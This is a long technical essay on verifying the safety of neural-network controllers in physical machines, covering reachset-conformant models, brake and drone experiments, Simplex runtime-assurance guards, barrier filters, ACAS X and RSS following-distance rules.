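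The main weakness of contracts is that other road users have not agreed to follow them. A car that hits a stationary lorry stops far more sharply than it could by braking, so its driver breaks the motorway contract unintentionally. Contracts for different neighbours also depend on one another, since braking hard for the car ahead is safe only if the driver behind has left enough room.

Still, the assumptions can be tested. A robotaxi fleet that covers 4 million miles a week could record how often a driver ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit B, or cuts in closer than a rule allows. Those rates would show how useful a contract is on a particular road. A contract may be useful if drivers break it once in a million miles, but it would provide little evidence of safety if they broke it every day.

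### When a proof applies to the machine

The robot itself can also depart from its model. A proof applies to the machine only if the model, including its bounds on disturbances, contains everything the machine can do. Researchers call this property reachset conformance. In symbols, if Yₖ is the set of possible measurements at step k, then

Yₖ(model) ⊇ Yₖ(machine)

for every step and every permitted start and input. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes the condition as both necessary and sufficient for carrying safety properties over from model to machine. It is easy to see why it is necessary. If the machine can do one thing that the model cannot, the requirement "never do that" holds for the model and fails for the machine.

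Nobody can prove that a model covers every possible run of a physical machine, so engineers check it on a sample of runs. They start with an ordinary model and add error terms to its equations, for example for friction or sensor readings. They then run the machine and calculate the smallest limits on those errors for which every recorded run stays inside the sets of states the model computes as reachable. Any safety proof has to use these limits.

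The approach can also handle motion that is not smooth. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) presents conformant models of two real robots, each with three degrees of freedom, that touch objects as they work. The models include uncertainty in the moment of contact as well as in the motion. A model of a walking robot would need the same added uncertainty each time a foot lands or lifts.

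### Eight tests of a brake

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) followed these steps on a car brake. They ran eight tests on a bench with a real disc, caliper and hydraulic unit. In each test, they applied the brake at the same commanded pressure from the equivalent of 100 kilometres per hour and recorded 1.5 seconds of data. The tests differed in temperature and surface, and included a wet disc and a corroded one.

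The model has six error terms. The researchers set the limits on these terms from six of the tests and held back two. The model's computed sets contained both held-back runs, so a single model covered conditions that would otherwise need many separate models.

The statistical guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. If the engineer fits p limits to n tests, the average probability that the model contains a new run is at least

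1 − p/(n + 1).

With six limits and six tests, the guarantee is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Guaranteeing 99% would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests. The formula covers only new runs drawn from the same conditions as the old ones, so it does not apply if a driver presses the pedal differently.

The researchers then doubled a setting in the hydraulic unit's pressure controller and ran one more test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the measurements fell outside what the old model allowed, so they had to widen one limit from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. This small software change invalidated the old model and any proof based on it.

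Retraining a learned controller does not necessarily have this effect, because the network is not part of the plant. Its weights are known exactly and need no error terms. But a new network may drive the machine in ways the old tests did not cover, such as braking more sharply. The engineer would then have to test the plant again.

Lützow and colleagues also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, even when the parts form a feedback loop. A drone maker could therefore test motors, airframe and sensors separately. But the combined sets are usually wider than those of a model fitted to the whole machine, because each part's model has to allow for the worst behaviour of the others. The combined model also has as many limits as its parts put together. For the researchers' two-part brake model, with 21 limits and eight tests, the formula gives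 a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

### Wide bounds and failed proofs

Wider error limits make it more likely that the model contains the machine, but they also make the proof harder. Take the simple loop in which each state is half the previous one, and add a disturbance w of at most W:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w.

If x starts within 2W of zero, it stays there, because half of 2W plus W is 2W. Suppose the unsafe set begins at 0.62. The proof works for any W below 0.31. If tests show that the real disturbance can reach 0.4, x can build up to almost 0.8. No tool can then prove the system safe, so the engineer has to improve the controller or the machine.

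The same happens in the emergency-braking problem. From just under a third of the starting states, no controller could stop the car in time. If the proof also had to cover a slippery road, where full braking slows the car by only 5 m/s², that share would rise to about 46%.

Updating the limits during operation can keep them narrow. Farrell and colleagues use online reachability, which computes reachable sets during the mission, to account for ocean currents that an underwater robot's developers know only partly in advance. The robot can then allow for the current it is in instead of the strongest current anywhere. But the estimate of the current may come too late when conditions change suddenly.

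### A 38-gram drone in the wind

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) reports flights that show this trade-off on real hardware. A 38-gram Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight past two obstacles while three fans blew air across its path at 7.6 metres per second. The drone had to stay at least one metre from the centre of each obstacle.

The network in this experiment learns how the wind changes the drone's motion, but it does not fly the drone. A safety filter based on a barrier function uses the network's predictions to correct unsafe commands. The filter allows for prediction errors with a margin that it recalculates ten times a second from recent data. Pan and colleagues prove that the drone keeps its distance with a chosen probability, provided that the disturbance and the motion change smoothly enough.

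The researchers describe two ways of calculating the margin. The first follows from their theorem but is very conservative. In simulations with a single obstacle, it kept the version that learned during flight seven to eight times as far from the edge of the forbidden zone as the second did. The second, used in the real flights, relies on estimates of the error from successive position and speed readings. The researchers say its validity depends on how good those estimates are.

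| Controller in the wind | Share of time inside the one-metre limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious filter that does not learn | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Two earlier adaptive filters | About 53% | 0.06 m |
| Pan and colleagues' four versions | 0.38% to 1.43% | 0.12 to 0.18 m |

The figures are averages over five trials. The new method was far safer than the earlier adaptive filters, but all four versions broke the limit. The worst version spent about two seconds of a 150-second flight inside the limit and came within about 0.88 metres of an obstacle's centre. The margin's confidence level was 90%, so occasional violations don't contradict the theory. The cautious filter broke the limit least but kept the drone further away.

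In the laboratory, cameras around the room measured the drone's position 120 times a second, the researchers entered the obstacles' positions in advance, and a laptop did the calculations and sent commands by radio. A delivery drone would have to find its own position, detect obstacles such as washing lines and trees, and carry its own computer.

### Other flights and drives

Only one of the hardware demonstrations considered here, the small racing car with lidar, ran networks that a tool had verified in closed loop. The car still crashed with some of these networks after Ivanov and colleagues had covered the shiny surfaces, because the covers did not remove every lidar fault.

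Researchers have flown learned controllers in more demanding settings, but they tested them in flight rather than verifying them formally. *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes flights of up to eight Crazyflie drones, which held formations and flew through a group of other moving drones. Each drone ran its own network on board 500 times a second, and cameras in the room supplied positions. The drones sometimes collided but recovered and kept flying.

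The swarm's networks were tiny, with layers of 16 and 8 neurons in the parts that process a drone's own state and its neighbours. Verification tools can handle far larger networks, but eight drones with twelve variables each have 96 in total, eight times as many as the largest plant in the competition.

*Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024) reports that a learned controller flew a Crazyflie successfully, and concludes that such controllers can "transfer into real-world conditions". The flights took place in a closed room to reduce gusts and the reflections that could disturb the motion-capture cameras, but a product cannot avoid wind or reflections.

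| Demonstration | What a proof covers | What only tests support | What the laboratory supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' drone in wind | Keeping a distance with a chosen probability, given smooth motion and the cautious margin | The flights, which used the approximate margin | Positions of drone and obstacles; computing; steady wind |
| Ivanov and colleagues' racing car | 7 of the 12 networks driven, for seven seconds in a modelled corridor | Driving with real lidar readings | An empty corridor of known dimensions; covers for shiny surfaces |
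| Swarm of up to eight drones | Nothing | Formation flying and recovery from collisions | Positions of all the drones |
| Learned controller in a closed room | Nothing | Following a planned path | Position; shelter from gusts and reflections |

### An experiment that would decide more

A better experiment would combine a closed-loop proof with conformance tests on the same machine. The competition's quadrotor is a good candidate, because CORA has already proved its altitude requirement in still air. Researchers could build a drone that matches the model, add an error limit for each of the model's twelve variables, and set the limits from real flights. By the formula for the brake tests, they would need 11,999 flights for a 99.9% chance that the model contains a new flight, or about 17 hours in the air at five seconds per flight.

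They would then run CORA again with the measured limits. A successful proof would be strong evidence that verification can cover a real drone and not just its equations. If the limits were too wide for the proof to succeed, sceptics would have a measured example to support their doubts about physical machines. The next tests could add a second drone, known only by its maximum speed and acceleration, and replace the room's cameras with onboard sensors.

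Even after a success, the team would need about 12 million flights, or nearly two years of continuous flying, to reduce the chance that a flight falls outside the model from one in a thousand to one in a million. Conformance tests therefore have the same problem as counting miles without a death. Unlike a mile without a death, though, each flight gives engineers a measurement of how close the machine came to the edge of its model. If the measurements stayed far inside the limits in every kind of weather, engineers would have good reason to trust the model well before 12 million flights.

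## Verified guards around unverified controllers

Supporters of the third view would verify a guard once and leave the network unverified, no matter how often its developers retrain it. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and some aircraft already use it.

### Simplex: a backup and a rule for switching

The classic design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller, which may be an unverified neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simpler backup controller before the machine gets into danger. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the standard arrangement, in which engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can be far less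 capable than the network. A delivery robot's backup, for example, might only be able to stop the robot.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room. Suppose a car is d metres from an obstacle and moving at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. Define

h = d − v²/(2b).

The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle if the car braked fully now. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5 and the obstacle 12 metres away, h is 12 − 10 = 2 metres. Under full braking h stays constant, so the car stops two metres short. If the module always switches to full braking before h falls below zero, the car never hits the obstacle.

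Suppose the module checks ten times a second and the network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, h would be 0.4 metres, so the module allows the command. Repeating the command would bring h to −1.3 metres, so the module brakes instead.

Researchers have adapted Simplex to learned controllers in several ways. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) derives the switching rule automatically from a barrier function for the backup controller. It reports that this design kept a small power grid safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural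 network. In traditional Simplex, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the network take over again when it is safe to do so, and retrains it on the commands that caused the switch.

### Filters that correct a command

A barrier filter changes the network's command as little as possible instead of handing control to a backup. At each step it finds the command u closest to the network's command that satisfies

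rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall.

In the braking example, if the car brakes at a, then h falls at a rate of v(1 − a/b). The filter therefore requires

a ≥ b(1 − γh/v).

With γ = 1 per second and the figures above, the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. If the network outputs 2, the filter raises it to 4, but it does not change an output of 4.5. If the obstacle is 20 metres away instead of 12, h is 10 metres and the car may coast. A larger γ delays the intervention. With γ = 3, the car at 12 metres would need to brake at only 2 metres per second squared.

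The filter depends on accurate inputs. If the sensor overstates the distance by 3 metres, the obstacle is 9 metres away and the true h is −1 metre. The guarantee then fails, because even with full braking from that moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 3 metres per second. A filter using the false reading would brake less at first, and the car would hit at about 5 metres per second if the network never requested braking.

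Few machines have a safety function as simple as this one. For the rest, researchers can train a network to serve as the barrier and verify it offline, as Vertovec and colleagues did. Another method is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state many times a second and measure how close the machine would come to a limit.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used simulation to guard a modified F-16 fighter. Their backup is a level 180-degree turn. The aircraft executes a mixture of two commands,

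(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command,

where λ is close to 0 when the simulated turn stays well within all limits and reaches 1 when it only just does. During five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to fly through a floor, a ceiling and an invisible wall in the airspace. The aircraft crossed none of them in any of the 14 tests.

The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The researchers enforced this limit by capping the command, and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way their model did not allow for. The model has eight state variables, treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out wind. The pilot was human, so the flights did not test the guard against a network's mistakes. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of technology.

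### Guards in aircraft and cars

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System guards against hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, less than two years after the air force installed it. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue is evidence from service, like a crash rate, and does not prove that the system would recover the jet from every dive.

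Researchers have proved more about ACAS X, a family of systems that the FAA developed to succeed the collision-avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X gives the pilot vertical advisories, such as "do not climb", which it takes from a huge table of precomputed scores. The table poses a similar problem to a neural network, because an optimisation program produced it and nobody can read through it. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) describes how replacing one version's tables with a network reduced the storage needed from 2 gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes. Networks of this kind have since become standard test problems for verifiers.

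Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, proved a safe region for each advisory rather than verifying the table itself. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which the two aircraft will not come too close if the pilot follows the advisory. The proof assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly, that the other aircraft flies straight, and that the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

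They then compared the regions with the table at all 649 billion grid points. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, they found 15 billion points (2.3%) where the table's advice was outside the safe region although safer advice existed. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory could help, so 97.7% is not the share of points with safe advice. Neither percentage is a rate for real encounters, because the grid is finest where the danger is greatest and the system would often have corrected itself with a later advisory.

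In one of these cases, a climbing aircraft would have crossed a descending aircraft's altitude without conflict, but the table's advice, "do not climb", made it level off on a collision course. The cause was a poor estimate of when the two aircraft would pass each other, and the designers began improving that estimate.

Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the safe regions as a guard, which would replace any advisory outside its region with a safe one. The safety theorem, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates it, already has this form. In words:

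start in the safe region → [(issue only advisories that pass the region's test, or keep the old one; pilot responds; aircraft move)*] no collision.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within limits, and proves conditions under which the first pilot always has a safe response. The other aircraft's vertical acceleration must stay below a known limit, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

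For cars, the best-known counterpart is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

v₁T + ½aT² + (v₁ + aT)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B).

The car behind travels at v₁ and may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its reaction time T, then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead travels at v₂ and brakes no harder than B. With the motorway example's figures (30 metres per second, one second, b = 5 and B = 8) and a = 3, the required gap is 84 metres. The motorway proof requires about 64 metres because it lets the following car hold its speed but not accelerate during the reaction time.

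The argument for RSS is an induction, like the one for the vehicle platoon. If a car starts with a safe gap and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes too small, it never hits the car ahead, provided that car's driver keeps to the assumed limit. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and hidden pedestrians. Mobileye aims for its car never to cause a crash. The proof covers the rules but does not establish that a car's perception system measures the gap correctly or that a particular software release follows the rules.

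Aviation also has a standard for guards. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lets developers offer runtime assurance when a function is too complex for the traditional design-time assurance process. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the FAA and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind a revision of the practice. The practice provides an architecture, but developers have to supply evidence that their own monitor and backup work. That evidence may have to be very strong. Hobbs and colleagues cite one in a billion flight hours as commercial aviation's benchmark for an "extremely improbable" failure.

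### A learned barrier on unfamiliar maps

A barrier network verified for one arrangement of obstacles normally needs retraining and a new proof for any other. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) tried to avoid this by training a barrier for a single obstacle, using the drone's state relative to that obstacle as input. On a map with several obstacles, the filter evaluates the same network once per obstacle and looks for a command that satisfies all the resulting constraints.

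This works only if the relative description contains everything needed to predict how it will change. For a flying machine, that includes whether an obstacle is above or below it. A rotor can push the machine up hard but cannot pull it down, so it slows an ascent no faster than gravity does. In simulations, a planar aircraft started fast from below in 65 positions where braking alone would have prevented a crash. It crashed 16 times with a barrier that lacked this information and 5 times with one that had it.

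The main test used a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, on maps with one to four spherical obstacles. The network is the guard, and the controller it corrects is conventional. An added check simulates each proposed command for 0.05 seconds, and one version then simulates 1.3 seconds of braking. If the barrier value turns negative for any obstacle, the filter searches for a safer command and brakes if it finds none. With either version of the check, the drone never collided in 576 flights from rest. Without the check, it collided in 5 of the 576.

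| Part of the system | How Bhave and Khound established it |
|---|---|
| A valid barrier for one sphere carries over to every sphere | Proved mathematically |
| Barrier networks for two simpler, planar vehicles | Bound propagation on randomly chosen small boxes of states; 99.6% and 97.2% passed |
| Barrier network for the quadrotor | Tested only at sampled states; 99.98% passed in ordinary flight and 99.1% at hover |
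| One command can satisfy every obstacle's constraint | Assumed; false at one time step in 1,152 flights |
| The added check and the emergency braking | Not verified |

The study is careful about these distinctions, which make its zero collisions a test result rather than a proof. By the calculation used for miles without a death, 576 flights without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about one collision in 190 flights. That calculation assumes independent flights, and flights on the same map are not independent. The check intervened in 2 to 13% of time steps, so the result depends a good deal on parts that nobody has verified. The check was also not enough by itself. Without the barrier constraint, the drone collided in 10 or 23 of 288 flights, depending on the version of the check.

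When the drone started from rest, a hand-designed barrier did about as well as the learned one. With the longer check, it also had no collisions on the 24 held-out maps, and the drone reached its goal in 99.3% of flights, compared with 97.2% for the learned barrier. But the learned barrier recognised more of the fast starts as safe, 48 compared with 27.

### Checking a certificate during operation

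Verifying a barrier network over every state takes a lot of computation, and a machine visits only a tiny fraction of those states. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the network only where the machine might soon go. At each step, a monitor computes an over-approximation of the states the machine could reach within a chosen look-ahead. If this region touches the unsafe set, the monitor verifies the parts of the barrier's edge inside the region. The monitor needs the limits on the controller's commands, but it doesn't need access to the controller itself.

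The approach was tested on a simulated satellite with six state variables that approaches another satellite and updates its thrust every tenth of a second. For one barrier network, with 8 layers of 16 neurons, an offline verifier had produced no result after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

For a deeper network that the offline verifier had shown to be invalid, the monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second look-ahead and in 181 with a 20-second look-ahead. An invalid certificate can therefore work well enough over short periods. But a longer look-ahead also gives more warnings about states that the satellite would never have reached. Henzinger and colleagues add that a warning near the edge of the safe region may come too late for the backup to help. Their guarantee also requires every check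 to finish on time, which an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not establish.

### Where guards fail

Perception is the most serious weakness, as the 3-metre error showed. An engineer could restore the guarantee by subtracting the largest possible error from every reading, but nobody can yet prove how large a camera's error can be. The guards with the best record avoid this problem because they can locate the ground, an invisible wall or an aircraft that transmits its position without recognising it in an image.

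A guard also needs a safe backup action, and stopping is not always possible. The F-16's level turn shows that a backup can keep the machine moving, as long as the machine can sustain it. A drone can similarly hover until its battery runs low, so its backup must eventually include a landing site. In some states no action is safe, such as when two aircraft are head-on and too close for any advisory to prevent a collision. In Bhave and Khound's tests with fast starts towards an obstacle, braking could have saved the drone in only 103 of 288 cases. The drone survived all 103 and crashed in nearly all the others. The guard must be in control early enough to keep the machine out of such states.

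Early intervention makes a robot less useful, however. The learned barrier classed only 48 of those 103 recoverable starts as safe. Singletary and colleagues report that their guard began to act well above the altitude floor, and that the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Needless interventions can be dangerous in traffic, where another driver is often close behind. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 252,000 checks in a seven-hour day. If one check in a million caused unnecessary hard braking, each car would brake needlessly about every four days, and a fleet of 3,800 cars would do so nearly a thousand times a day.

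Designers can reduce this problem by making the guard wait until the last moment at which it can still keep the system safe, as in the verified guard described by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues. But the later a guard acts, the more it depends on an accurate model. In the braking example, the guard assumes the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared and calculates that the car can stop with 2 metres to spare. If worn brakes deliver only 4, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop and has only 12.

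Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee is invalid when the machine's behaviour differs significantly from the guard's model. As with closed-loop proofs, the remedy is to measure the model's errors and allow for them. This is easier for a guard, because its model has to predict only the backup manoeuvre and the moment before it. For example, testing a car's full braking on many surfaces takes much less work than testing everything a network might make the car do.

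### The distance that remains

A guard helps most by removing the limit on how long a safety guarantee lasts. Like the motorway proof, a proof that a safety function never falls below zero applies for any length of time, as long as its assumptions hold.

State dimension also becomes much less of an obstacle, because simulating one backup manoeuvre takes little computation even for a machine with many variables. Singletary and colleagues report that an earlier version of their guard, which used a 13-variable model, stopped a quadrotor flying outdoors at over 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a virtual wall. If each neighbouring road user has its own barrier, 30 road users can be handled as 30 constraints on the command instead of one problem with 120 variables. Somebody would still have to prove that a single command can satisfy all 30 constraints, which Bhave and Khound assume.

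Guards help less with a robot's surroundings. RSS and the ACAS X games allow for other people's choices, which the competition's problems mostly leave out, but only by assuming limits on braking and acceleration. Bhave and Khound's obstacles are motionless spheres at exactly known positions. A guard that had to allow for everything a pedestrian could do would limit a car to the walking-to-jogging speeds calculated earlier.

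A guard simplifies the perception problem only if it needs less information than the network does. A guard that prevents collisions needs only the distance to an object, not its identity, and lidar can measure distance without a learned network. But in Ivanov and colleagues' corridor, shiny surfaces made walls appear as open gaps in the lidar readings, so a guard using the same readings would have let the car drive on.
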